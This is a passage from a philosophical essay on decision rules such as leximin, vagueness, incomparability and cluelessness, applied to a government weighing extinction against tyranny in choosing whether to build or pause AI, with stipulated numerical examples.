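| Extinction in 100 years, tyranny, extinction in 10 years | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction in 100 years, extinction in 10 years, tyranny | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction in 100 years, then the other two equally bad | Yes | Yes |
| Tyranny and extinction in 100 years equally bad, then extinction in 10 years | No | Yes |
| Tyranny, extinction in 100 years, extinction in 10 years | No | Yes |

Under both the narrow and the wide sharpening, some permissible orderings rank the tyranny as worse than the earlier extinction and others rank it as less bad, so those two are determinately on a par. The later extinction is less bad than the tyranny in every ordering permissible under the narrow sharpening, but not in every ordering permissible under the wide one. It is therefore indeterminate whether the later extinction is less bad than the tyranny or on a par with it.

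The model answers Broome's claim that vagueness rules out unranked pairs, but it doesn't show whether any exist. That depends on whether reasonable people may differ in their preferences between the two catastrophes, or whether it is only indeterminate which preference is right. Dorr and colleagues also object to defining "better" by required preferences. Suppose the only permissible attitudes are preferring $x$ to $y$ and being indifferent between them. On Rabinowicz's definitions, $x$ is then at least as good as $y$ but the converse is false, and even so $x$ does not count as better. Rabinowicz accepts this consequence, which Dorr and colleagues reject.

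### Can a decision settle the question?

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang concedes that most writers on hard comparisons now favour vagueness, but objects that it is the wrong kind of explanation. We can settle a borderline case by stipulation. If we have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald" and one man is on the borderline, we can put him in either group and there is nothing left to argue about. But suppose a teacher cannot say which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful, and arbitrarily declares that Timmy's beats Tommy's. How the paintings compare is still as open as before. Chang calls this "resolutional remainder" and explains it by parity. The paintings are on a par, so the teacher's declaration is false and cannot settle the matter.

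The objection is quite persuasive for catastrophes. If a parliament passed a law declaring tyranny worse than extinction, nobody would consider the question settled. Some defenders of vagueness attribute this only to the high stakes, but the finger paintings prompt the same reaction, and very little depends on them.

Elson's reply to an earlier version of the argument is better. If two judges know everything relevant and agree that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, they cannot also have a real dispute, on grounds of creativity, about which one belongs in the "more creative" pile. If they do, at least one of them doesn't believe the case is hard in the required sense. A defender of vagueness can add that a law about the word "worse" would still let people ask which is worse in the old sense, and that question would still have no determinate answer. Chang has described something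 real about hard choices, but both views seem able to account for it.

Chang also doubts that Broome can arrange outcomes in a series that gets steadily better, because a small change can bring in a new kind of value, or upset a balance so that an apparent improvement makes things worse. The first problem also limits Chang's own chaining argument. But Broome needs such series for hard comparisons in general, whereas Chang needs only one.

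### An answer that nobody can know

Epistemicism is the view that borderline cases have answers we can never discover. On this view, some exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but we couldn't find it by examining people's heads or studying the word "bald". Epistemicism implies that "extinction in ten years is worse than this tyranny" is either true or false, even if someone who knew every other fact couldn't find out which.

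This doesn't immediately exclude unranked pairs, because there could be a range of dates on which extinction is unranked against the tyranny, even if nobody can know exactly where the range starts and ends. Epistemicists who reject such a range argue that if extinction on some date is exactly as bad as the tyranny, then every later extinction is less bad and every earlier one is worse, which leaves no room for the range. If there is no such date, then we know that no extinction in the range is exactly as bad as the tyranny, and it seems doubtful that we could know this. They conclude that people who believe in incomparability wrongly think there is no ranking because they cannot know what it is.

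That conclusion depends on epistemicism being true and on hard comparisons being cases of vagueness. Someone who believes that some pairs are unranked can also reject the step about equality. If they accept the small-improvement argument, they will think we can know that the two catastrophes are not equally bad.

Critics of epistemicism usually object that hidden sharp boundaries are implausible. Its defenders reply that other theories have them too. If the admissible values of $k$ range from 5 to 50, there is an exact date, year 50, after which extinction becomes determinately less bad than the tyranny, and that date seems no easier to find than a precise value of $k$. A supervaluationist can say that the range of admissible values is itself vague, but then we can ask whether there is a sharp boundary between the values that are determinately admissible and those that are not.

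If epistemicism is true and every pair of outcomes is ranked or equal, leximin gives a definite verdict in every case. But nobody can know the verdict in borderline cases, or confirm an exact tie if there is one.

### Is everything comparable?

Dorr and colleagues defend comparability without relying on the collapsing principle or any particular theory of vagueness, though they assume that every statement is either true or not true. In their view, if two things can both have a property to some degree, then either one has it to a greater degree or they have it equally. The requirement that both things can have the property excludes meaningless comparisons, such as whether a song is hairier than a number.

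Their main evidence is how we reason in ordinary language. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" we infer that Kyle's is better, and from "Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's" that Kyle's is at least as good. If the papers could be unranked, both premises could be true and both conclusions false. Yet the inferences seem safe, even though papers can be good in many ways. Likewise, it sounds contradictory to say that the tyranny is not as bad as extinction but deny that extinction is worse.

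One might reply that people hear "isn't as good as" as meaning "is worse than" because they rarely have unranked things in mind. Or one might give "worse" a special sense in moral theory. Dorr and colleagues allow that people can invent relations that leave some pairs unranked, as logicians do when they use "stronger than" to mean that one statement entails another. But they think comparability also holds for phrases such as "more reason". Anyone who says that we have neither more nor less reason to avoid extinction than to avoid tyranny, nor equal reason to avoid both, would have to give that phrase a special sense too.

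A companion paper, *Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2021), argues that many supposed counterexamples to comparability come from carelessness about vagueness. People say "this is not at least as good as that" when they are entitled to say only that it is not *definitely* at least as good. This diagnosis is plausible for extinction and tyranny, since few people who hesitate between them would distinguish the two claims.

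Another set of arguments relies on a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. The corresponding principle for "extremely bad" is that if one outcome is extremely bad and another is not, the first is worse. Suppose the tyranny is unranked with extinction in any year from 5 to 50, and that, by some demanding standard, extinction in year 29 is extremely bad and extinction in year 30 is not. If the tyranny is extremely bad, it is worse than extinction in year 30, and if it is not, it is less bad than extinction in year 29. Either way, the tyranny is ranked against one of these outcomes, which contradicts the supposition that it is unranked with both.

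*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of unranked pairs. An example gives a natural reason to doubt the principle. Suppose "extremely bad" means worse than some benchmark, such as a long and terrible war. The tyranny could be worse than the war while extinction is unranked with the war. The tyranny would then be extremely bad and extinction would not, but it would not follow that the tyranny is worse than extinction. Dorr and colleagues could answer that this example assumes unranked pairs are possible, which they deny. Even if the principle fails, their argument from "isn't as good as" remains, because it does not use the principle.

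### Leximin on every sharpening

The results below are inferred from the definitions of leximin and of a sharpening, not taken from the works discussed here. Leximin determinately selects an option if it selects that option on every sharpening. If it selects different options on different sharpenings, it is indeterminate which option leximin selects.

Suppose Build's worst case has a value anywhere from −110 to −90, and Pause's worst case anywhere from −109 to −89. These numbers are again stipulated. The second-worst outcomes are still −20 for Build and −60 for Pause, so Build wins if the worst cases tie exactly.

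The ranges of possible values for the two worst cases overlap almost completely, but whether leximin selects an option depends on how the values vary together. Suppose both worst cases are extinctions that differ only in date. It may be vague how bad extinction is, but any sharpening that makes one worse makes the other worse by the same amount. The values for Build and Pause might be −110 and −109, or −90 and −89. Pause is one point better on every sharpening, so leximin determinately selects it.

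Now suppose Build risks extinction, Pause risks tyranny, and the values of these worst cases vary independently. One sharpening may put Build at −105 and Pause at −95, which favours Pause, while another reverses the numbers and favours Build. If we allow only whole numbers, each worst case has 21 possible values, which gives 441 combinations.

| How the values vary | Pause's worst case less bad | Exact tie | Build's worst case less bad | Leximin's verdict |
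|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 21 | 0 | 0 | Determinately Pause |
| Independently | 231 | 20 | 190 | Indeterminate |

The second-worst outcomes count only on the 20 sharpenings with an exact tie, about 4.5% of the total. On every other sharpening, improving Build's second-worst outcome from −20 to +40 would change nothing. If we allow tenths of a point, the share of ties falls below 0.5%, and it keeps shrinking as the scale gets finer. So someone who looks to the other outcomes because it is vague which catastrophe is worse is not applying leximin. The counts also don't mean that Pause is probably the better choice, because sharpenings are different ways of making "worse" precise, not possibilities one of which will turn out to be true.

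When vagueness is one-sided, as in Carlson's example, the tie-breaker can matter. Suppose both options could end in the same extinction on the same day, but after a pause people would leave behind a complete archive of human culture that nobody will ever read. It may be indeterminate whether the archive makes the outcome any less bad, although it does not make it worse. On some sharpenings Pause's worst case is slightly better, and on all the others the worst cases tie exactly. If the second-worst outcomes are −20 for Build and −60 for Pause, leximin selects Pause where Pause's worst case is better and Build where the worst cases tie. If we swap the second-worst outcomes, leximin selects Pause on every sharpening, although it is still indeterminate whether Pause's worst case is better. The collapsing principle would rule out such cases by making Pause's worst case determinately better, so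 the dispute about the principle can affect what leximin selects.

Two outcomes can also be determinately tied even when it is vague how bad they are. If building and pausing could both lead to exactly the same extinction, the two worst cases have the same value on every sharpening, so they are determinately tied and leximin compares the second-worst outcomes as usual.

Sharpenings also remove the circle among X (building quickly), Y (pausing) and X+ (building with precautions), whose worst outcomes were, respectively, extinction in ten years, tyranny, and extinction in thirteen years. If $k$ is below 13, extinction in thirteen years is less bad than the tyranny, so leximin selects X+. If $k$ is above 13, the tyranny is the least bad of the three, so leximin selects Y. If $k$ is exactly 13, the worst outcomes of Y and X+ tie, and leximin selects Y because its second-worst outcome is better.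 Leximin never selects X, so it determinately rejects X, but it is indeterminate whether it selects Y or X+.

### Acting when it is indeterminate what one ought to do

If extinction and tyranny were unranked, and a person could choose any unbeaten option, then building and pausing would both be determinately permissible. If it is instead vague which is worse, leximin requires building on some sharpenings and pausing on others, so neither choice is determinately permissible or determinately wrong. Dorr and colleagues think there is almost always one thing we ought to do. If so, a government may have exactly one right choice even though it is indeterminate which one it is.

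A government can still act when it is vague which catastrophe is worse. Elson thinks that when we must classify a borderline case and the rules of the task don't determine how, we can only decide arbitrarily, by tossing a coin or adopting a general policy. Whatever we do, it will be indeterminate whether we got it right. Since this is true of both options, it is no reason to avoid either.

Broome thinks that permissibility comes in degrees. Every sharpening on which extinction in year 10 is less bad than the tyranny is also one on which extinction in year 40 is less bad than the tyranny, and some other sharpenings favour only the later extinction. Choosing the later extinction over the tyranny is therefore *more* permissible than choosing the earlier one over it. Degrees of permissibility do not help us choose between Build and Pause when their worst cases vary independently, because the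 sharpenings that favour Pause do not include those that favour Build, and Broome's method does not involve counting the sharpenings on each side.

Vagueness matters most in practice when there are several choices in a row. Take again the government that turns down one way of building, pauses, and later switches to a worse way. Suppose the pause risks tyranny, the way of building it turned down risked extinction in year 13, and the worse way risks extinction in year 10. If $k$ is below 13, pausing was wrong, because extinction in year 13 would have been less bad than the tyranny. If $k$ is 13 or more, switching was wrong, because the tyranny is less bad than extinction in year 10. So the government has determinately made a mistake, though it may be indeterminate which choice was the mistake.

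Broome counts this as an advantage of the vagueness view, because it explains what went wrong when somebody ends up with a worse option than one they turned down. Chang thinks the view is wrong about hard choices. She believes they leave people free to change direction in life, even if they end up worse off. Someone who gives up banking for interior design, and later returns to a banking job without the annual bonus, has lost something but need not have been irrational. Like Chang's point about commitment, this fits career choices better than government decisions, because other people would die three years earlier if a government changed its mind.

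A government can avoid such a mistake by using the same sharpening for both choices. If it treats $k$ as 20 throughout, it will keep the pause, and if it treats $k$ as 8, it will build in the safer way from the start. Although the choice of sharpening is arbitrary, the government has a reason to keep to the one it chose. But Broome denies that an earlier choice binds us. If a government regrets the pause, choosing it may have been its main mistake. It can no longer undo that choice, and switching to the worse way of building may be the closest it can come to correcting the mistake.

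## Does not knowing how bad the worst cases are make them incomparable?

Vagueness and incomparability are problems about value, so they can remain even if a government knows exactly what would happen under building and under pausing. No government knows that, and ignorance can also stop people from ranking the two options, even when the possible outcomes are easy to rank. If two extinctions are identical except that one happens later, the later one is plainly less bad, but people may not know whether building or pausing would lead to it. More evidence could answer that question, but it would not help people rank extinction against tyranny if the two are incomparable.

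When the evidence doesn't support any particular probabilities, some philosophers use a set of probability distributions, each an admissible way of weighing the evidence. An option then has a set of expected values instead of a single one. These distributions resemble the sharpenings of a vague word such as "worse", but they assign probabilities to events instead of fixing what the word means.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) applies the maximality rule, which permits any option that no other option beats, to cases of this kind, where the indirect effects of our actions matter enormously and are very hard to foresee. Mogensen concludes that many priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, seem to conflict with reasonable assumptions about choice under uncertainty.

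### The argument from unawareness

In a series of online essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni made a more sweeping argument about impartial altruists, who want to improve overall welfare and count everyone affected, however distant in space or time. Many consequences that would matter to them have been imagined only vaguely or not at all, which DiGiovanni calls unawareness. Some of it comes from coarse descriptions, such as "a misaligned AI takes over", which covers both an indifferent AI and a spiteful one, though the two could lead to futures of very different value. The rest comes from possibilities nobody has thought of. Someone who had never heard of the problem of aligning AI with human aims might try to speed up superintelligence to prevent other disasters.

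DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) restates the argument in three premises.

1. To prefer one action for its overall consequences, we need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect that value to be higher, lower or exactly equal.
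3. Our understanding of how any action affects the whole future is that coarse.

If all three are true, impartial altruism does not justify preferring any action to any other. DiGiovanni adds that other norms, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

The rule behind the second premise requires unanimity. If $P$ is the set of admissible distributions,

$$A \text{ is better than } B \iff EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) \text{ for every } p \in P.$$

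Two options are tied if their expected values are equal under every distribution. If they are not tied and neither is better, they are incomparable.

A worked example shows how easily the distributions can disagree. It concerns an intervention meant to make AI safer, and its numbers are rough guesses. The intervention lowers the probability of a future under a rogue AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the probability of a future under benevolent humans by 1 point, under malevolent humans by 0.1, and of anything else by 0.9. If these futures have values of 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0, the net effect is

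$$-0.020(0.7)+0.010(2.0)+0.001(-0.2)+0.009(0)=+0.0058.$$

DiGiovanni then lowers the value of the benevolent future from 2.0 to 0.2 and keeps everything else the same. The result changes to −0.0122, so the intervention now does harm.

The result is negative whenever a future under benevolent humans is valued below 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI's future, because nearly half of the probability taken from the rogue AI goes to futures worth nothing. The example therefore doesn't depend on the value of 0.2, which many people would reject because it makes a future under benevolent humans worse than one under a rogue AI. It does assume a fairly high value for the rogue AI's future.

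DiGiovanni discusses pausing AI in a background essay to the series. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. It could also come too early for the research to apply to the dangerous systems, or hold back careful developers while reckless ones continue. DiGiovanni imagines someone who has weighed all this and still cannot say whether a pause would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose this person gives some weight to an open letter calling for a pause, and its signatures rise from 34,000 to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks the person would remain just as undecided, so the two sides cannot have been exactly balanced, because the new signatures would then have tipped the person toward a pause.

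### A worst-case reply

An essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, held by an online forum in August 2026, drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). One reply, *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, recommends asking which option has the less bad worst case, and says this question should always have an answer. Without a pause, the worst case is that people build and deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. With a pause, the worst case is that reckless developers build and use such a system anyway, and responsible developers release everything they have accumulated as soon as the pause ends. The essay concludes that these outcomes are equally severe and that the options are tied.

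The essay doesn't establish that the two worst cases are tied. Both include a misaligned system in use, but that could mean anything from a damaging accident to extinction, and the essay doesn't measure the harm in either case. As the essay describes them, only the worst case of pausing includes a sudden release, which is a reason to doubt the tie. If the release does any further harm, pausing has the worse worst case, and maximin selects building. The release would add no harm if the reckless developers' system had already killed everyone, but the essay doesn't say that it has.

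The essay also lists lost revenue and lost momentum among the downsides of pausing. If the catastrophes were exactly tied, lost revenue would break the tie, just as cheaper electricity would. The essay doesn't draw this conclusion, so its "tie" probably means only that the author can't tell which outcome is worse.

It is similarly loose about DiGiovanni's rule, which it describes as requiring an option to win in every scenario. The rule requires a higher *expected value* under every admissible probability distribution, which is easier to satisfy. For example, wearing a seat belt makes a few accidents worse but has the higher expected value on any reasonable view of the evidence.

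More usefully, the essay suggests asking how far people could reduce each worst case. Developers who continue could test their systems, monitor them and release them in stages, and governments could use a pause to agree on rules. This might make one worst case clearly less bad than the other. The essay leaves it to people in the industry to say how much these measures would achieve, so each worst case still has a wide range of possible values.

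### Comparing ranges

Suppose the worst case of Build is a takeover by a misaligned AI. Such a takeover could lead to many different futures, and each admissible distribution over them gives the takeover an average value. Say these averages run from −110 to −90 for the takeover, and from −112 to −85 for the worst case of Pause. The numbers are again stipulated.

| What is compared | Build | Pause | Less bad worst case |
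|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ends | −110 | −112 | Build |
| Upper ends | −90 | −85 | Pause |
| Values under every distribution | −110 to −90 | −112 to −85 | Neither |

People drawn to worst-case rules will probably compare the lower ends, which makes them pessimistic both about which outcome will occur and about how bad it is. The result can depend on how much people have studied each catastrophe. If research narrowed the range for Pause to between −105 and −92, its midpoint would still be −98.5, but comparing lower ends would now favour Pause and comparing upper ends would favour Build.

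A compromise is to take a weighted average of the two ends of each range. With the original ranges, Build wins only if the lower end gets more than five-sevenths of the weight, or about 71%. The evidence doesn't determine the weight, so a person has to choose it according to how cautious they want to be.

Unanimity leaves the two worst cases unranked no matter how their values are related. On a distribution that puts Pause at −112, Build is at −110 or better, so Build's worst case is less bad. On one that puts Pause at −85, Build is at −90 or worse, so Pause's worst case is less bad. This happens whenever one range extends beyond the other at both ends. Otherwise, overlapping ranges can still give a unanimous ranking when the values vary together.

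None of these methods makes leximin compare the second-worst outcomes, because the first two give a difference between the worst cases and the third gives no exact tie. Build's advantage of −20 over −60 therefore has no effect. As with vagueness, the two worst cases still tie exactly if they are the same catastrophe.

Several critics think unanimity is too strict a requirement. *A note against the maximality rule* considers someone who puts the probability that a pause lowers existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65. If a pause that works does as much good as a pause that backfires does harm, the expected value of pausing is between −0.1 and +0.3 times that amount. Most of the range favours pausing, but unanimity gives no ranking. If the lower probability were 0.51, pausing would be better under every distribution.

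Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to such abrupt changes and proposes that one option can be preferable to another by degrees. *Results* describes one possible measure, which takes the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. Applied to the worst cases of Build and Pause, this gives

$$\frac{-98.5-(-100)}{13.5+10}\approx 0.06,$$

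a very slight preference for Pause, on a scale where 1 means that the ranges only just touch. One of the competition's judges objected that the ends of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy in practice. That is a serious problem here, since moving the lower end for Pause from −112 to −116 would reverse the preference. Still, a score of 0.06 at least warns people that the preference is weak, which leximin doesn't do.

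### Acting on a best guess

The most direct reply to DiGiovanni is that people should settle on a precise best guess and act on it. They already do this in ordinary life, although unawareness affects every decision. Nobody can list all the ways eating a sandwich might do harm, but people eat sandwiches without suspending judgment. A reason can also be good even if we can't state it. Mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it.

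DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. We understand sandwiches well and have a long record of success with them, so any sensible way of filling in the missing details gives the same answer. Comparisons become arbitrary only when the answer depends on how we fill in those details. Successful forecasts of wars and elections are some evidence that people can judge complicated matters better than chance, but DiGiovanni points out that nobody has direct evidence that this skill extends to effects on the whole future.

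*The Train to Arbitraryland* asks where that point lies. Its first case is a button that is certain to cause human extinction, and almost anyone who thinks extinction is bad can see that pressing it would be worse than not pressing it. The later cases, which gradually become more realistic, include stopping a hostile superintelligence, preventing a nuclear first strike, and trying to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Each action has more ways to backfire than the one before. For instance, people who survived an attack might be better prepared for the next one. The essay doesn't find a boundary, but it shows that DiGiovanni's third premise needs one. Building and pausing are very unlike the button case, because nobody can stipulate what either would lead to.

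Another argument for best guesses is that the effects nobody has thought of are as likely to favour one option as the other, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, answers that they would no longer cancel out after the next discovery. If we learn of a new way a policy could backfire, we should change our view of what else we may have missed, but we don't know by how much. A defender of best guesses can say that we should then make a new guess, but DiGiovanni considers the new guess just as arbitrary as the old one. I think the two sides are at a stalemate, because they disagree about whether a guess is still a reason to act when we cannot defend it against nearby alternatives.

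Relying on best guesses is riskier with leximin than with expected value. Suppose the true worst cases are −99 for Build and −100 for Pause, but the best guess swaps them. The mistake distorts an expected-value comparison by at most two points multiplied by the probability of the worst case. But it leads someone following leximin to choose Pause and accept a second-worst outcome of −60 instead of −20.

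### Expected value first, worst cases second

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts sets of probabilities but argues that they rule out more than DiGiovanni allows. Suppose there are two admissible distributions and a third policy, Slow, which continues development more slowly.

| Policy | Expected value, first distribution | Expected value, second distribution | Worst outcome |
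|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −10 | −40 | −100 |
| Slow | −30 | −30 | −95 |
| Pause | −40 | −10 | −105 |

Slow is never the best policy, but neither Build nor Pause beats it under both distributions, so unanimity permits it. Tossing a coin between Build and Pause has an expected value of −25 under either distribution, which is better than Slow's −30. Under standard assumptions, some random mixture will always beat a policy that is never best in this way. So we can sometimes justify preferring one option to another even when the distributions disagree about which policy is best.

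The judges, who included DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. One admired the argument but doubted that people can tell which real policies are never best. The essay offered a practical test, but a comment below it concedes that the test doesn't work. That judge also gave little weight to whether a policy is best under one distribution, since it might be terrible under another.

The philosopher Isaac Levi had already proposed a rule in the 1970s that deals with that worry by looking at worst cases. The rule first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one admissible distribution. An intermediate step then favours keeping options open. If several options still remain, the rule selects the one whose worst outcome is least bad. This reverses the order of leximin, which starts with worst cases.

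The reversal makes a large difference to the original example, in which Build has outcomes of −100, −20 and +50 and Pause has −99, −60 and +50. Suppose these occur in the same three states, in that order, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the first two. Then

$$EV(\text{Build})-EV(\text{Pause})=40p_2-p_1.$$

Pause has the higher expected value only if the first state is more than forty times as probable as the second. If no admissible distribution meets that condition, Levi's rule selects Build without comparing the worst cases. If some do and others don't, both options pass the first test, and Pause wins because its worst case is one point better. Under Levi's rule, then, a one-point difference can decide the choice only when the evidence permits very lopsided probabilities.

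The second step still needs worst cases that we can rank. If they are extinction and tyranny, and these are unranked, we cannot use the step to choose between them. If we know only that the value of one worst case is between −110 and −90 and the value of the other is between −112 and −85, we again have to decide which ends of the ranges to compare.

Levi's rule can also make the choice between two policies depend on a third. If only Build and Slow are available, each has the higher expected value under one of the two distributions in the table, and Slow wins because its worst outcome is −95. Once Pause is also available, Slow is no longer best under either distribution, so the rule eliminates it. Build then wins because its worst outcome is −100 and Pause's is −105. Adding Pause has therefore changed the choice from Slow to Build. Levi's defenders can say that the coin toss shows what was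 wrong with Slow. But the coin might select Pause, which has the lowest worst outcome of the three, and someone who cares about worst cases has good reason to prefer Slow to that gamble.

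## What happens if small differences between worst cases are treated as ties?

In the original example, leximin selects Pause because its worst case is one point less bad, at −99 instead of −100. Levi's rule makes it harder for such a small difference to decide the choice, but only by considering expected values first, which requires probabilities of some kind. Someone who wants to start with the worst cases can instead count two of them as tied if they differ by no more than a margin $\varepsilon$, called a tolerance band.

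To apply leximin with a band, we list the outcomes of each option from worst to best, as $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for A and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ for B. A beats B if, for some position $k$,

$$|a_i-b_i|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i<k, \quad\text{and}\quad a_k-b_k>\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the rule is ordinary leximin. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, the worst cases of Build (−100, −20, +50) and Pause (−99, −60, +50) count as tied. Build then wins because its second-worst outcome is forty points better. If the two options' values are swapped, Build has the slightly better worst case, but treating the worst cases as tied makes Pause win.

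If all the differences are within the band, neither option beats the other, even if one is a point better in every state. Leximin's main advantage over maximin is that it rules out such dominated options. To keep that advantage, a defender of the band can use exact leximin whenever the options differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ at every position.

### Why ignore a small difference?

One reason to treat small differences as ties is measurement error. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by three points or less, the employer treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. Nobody can score catastrophes as reliably as IQ tests score applicants, so a one-point gap between two catastrophes seems even less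 worth acting on.

This is a good reason to distrust the gap, but a weaker reason for a band. Suppose the score of each worst case has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five points, and that we know nothing else. If Pause scores one point better, there is about a 56% chance that its worst case really is less bad. The chance is about 76% whether the gap is 4.9 points or 5.1, yet with a band of 5 the first gap is treated as a tie and the second decides the choice.

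Errors in the two scores can also cancel out. Suppose the same virus kills everyone in both worst cases, but three good years later in one of them. A mistake about how bad extinction is affects both scores equally, and the later extinction is certainly less bad. A band based on the error in each score could still treat the two cases as tied. The band should depend on the error in the difference between the scores, which varies from one pair of cases to another.

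Another reason is that some differences are too small to notice. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, pointed out that the usual theory of preference assumes people can tell any two levels of utility apart, however close, and developed a theory without that assumption. The standard example is a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five. Someone who dislikes sweet coffee can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last, so indifference is not transitive. Luce called this structure a semiorder. In a semiorder, one thing counts as better than another only if it is better by more than a fixed amount.

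It makes sense to ignore a difference in sweetness that you can't taste, because taste is all that matters to you about the coffee. But the number of deaths in a catastrophe matters whether or not anyone can feel the difference. If −100 stands for the deaths of all eight billion people, 0 stands for no deaths, and every death counts the same, each point is 80 million deaths. Treating a five-point difference as a tie would then mean treating 7.6 billion and 8 billion deaths as tied, despite the 400 million additional deaths.

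The band might also stop trivial advantages from deciding the choice. Under exact leximin, slightly cheaper electricity can settle a choice between two otherwise equal catastrophes. With a band, the saving is too small to break the tie, so the choice depends on the second-worst outcomes. This seems a better reason for a band than the other two, because it doesn't depend on anyone's errors or on what anyone can perceive. But a trivial advantage can still be decisive at the edge of the band. If Pause's worst case is exactly five points better than Build's, the two count as tied and Build wins on the second-worst outcomes. Slightly cheaper electricity during the pause would push the gap just over five points, and Pause would win.

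### Three policies in a circle

A more serious problem appears when there are three options. Suppose a government can build now, pause briefly or pause for a long time. The numbers are again stipulated. Each step towards a longer pause makes the worst case slightly less bad and the second-worst outcome much worse.

| Policy | Worst outcome | Second-worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −100 | −20 |
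| Short pause | −96 | −40 |
| Long pause | −92 | −60 |

With a band of 5, we get the following comparisons.

1. The worst cases of building now and the short pause are four points apart, so they tie. Building now wins, because −20 is better than −40.
2. The worst cases of the short pause and the long pause are also four points apart. The short pause wins, because −40 is better than −60.
3. The worst cases of the long pause and building now are eight points apart. This is more than the band, so the long pause wins.

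Each policy loses to one of the others, just as X, Y and X+ did when we treated unranked catastrophes as tied. Tversky gives an example with the same structure, using job applicants, and calls the rule a lexicographic semiorder because it adds a tie-breaker to a semiorder.

The circle comes from combining the semiorder with the tie-breaker. If one worst case is more than five points better than a second, and the second is more than five points better than a third, then the first is more than ten points better than the third, so "better by more than five" is transitive. Without the tie-breaker, the long pause would beat building now and the other two pairs would stay tied. The tie-breaker ranks building now above the short pause and the short pause above the long one, because the worst cases in each of those pairs differ by only four points. The long pause still beats building now, because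 their worst cases differ by eight.

Whether these three policies form a circle depends on the width of the band.

| Width of the band | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | The long pause beats both of the others |
| At least 4 but less than 8 | Circle |
| At least 8 but less than 20 | Building now beats both of the others |

A government could avoid this circle by choosing a band of 3 or 10. But for any width it chooses, somebody could propose three policies that form a circle.

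If a parliament compares two of the policies and then puts the winner against the third, the policy it considers last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the policy. If the parliament starts with building now and the short pause, building now wins the first vote and then loses to the long pause. If it starts with the two pauses, the short pause wins the first vote and then loses to building now.

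Small steps can also add up. In another of Tversky's examples, a customer who plans to buy the basic version of a car for $2,089 agrees to power steering, a radio, power brakes and further extras, each of which seems cheap compared with the car. The total reaches $2,593, but the customer would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras. A government could relax its safety requirements in the same way. Suppose each change makes the worst case four points worse and the second-worst outcome six points better. The rule would rank each new policy above the one before it. But after twenty changes the worst case would be eighty points worse, and the rule would rank the original policy above the final one.

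### Do people choose in circles?

Tversky tested whether people follow this pattern when they choose between gambles. Across five gambles, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so a difference of 1/24 was easy to ignore. Tversky expected some of them to choose the bigger prize when the chances were close, and the better chance when the chances were far apart.

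Eight of the 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session showed signs of this pattern and returned for five weekly sessions. Over those sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose the gamble with the bigger prize in at least 75% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of the choices between the two extremes. Most participants said afterwards that people's preferences are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own had not been.

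Researchers still disagree about how many of these students really had circular preferences. According to Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, two researchers found an error in Tversky's statistical test in 1985, and correcting it left a clear violation for only one of the eight. More accurate methods now put the number at three, while a 2014 Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against transitivity for six. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. Birnbaum (2010) tested lexicographic semiorders in other ways and found that few people's choices fit any version of them. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, and concluded that some people do choose in circles. But for about a fifth of the participants,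 weighing all the differences against each other explained their choices better than ignoring the small ones.

So the band describes some people's choices between small gambles, but probably not most people's, and this leaves open whether a government should use one. Tversky doubted that circular choices are always irrational, because a simple rule can save effort and usually comes close to what a person really prefers. But this defence assumes that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". Tversky deliberately broke that assumption in his experiment by choosing gambles that would expose the circle. People also design AI policies, and many of them want a particular result, so a government that used a band could expect proposals that exploit it.

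### Looking at all the options together

The circle arises from comparing policies in pairs, so we could avoid it by considering them all at once. In this version of the rule, we find the least bad worst case, keep every policy whose worst case is within $\varepsilon$ of it, and choose the one with the best second-worst outcome. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, similarly extend Tversky's comparison of pairs to a general theory of choice, though they present it as a model of bounded rationality and not as an ideal.

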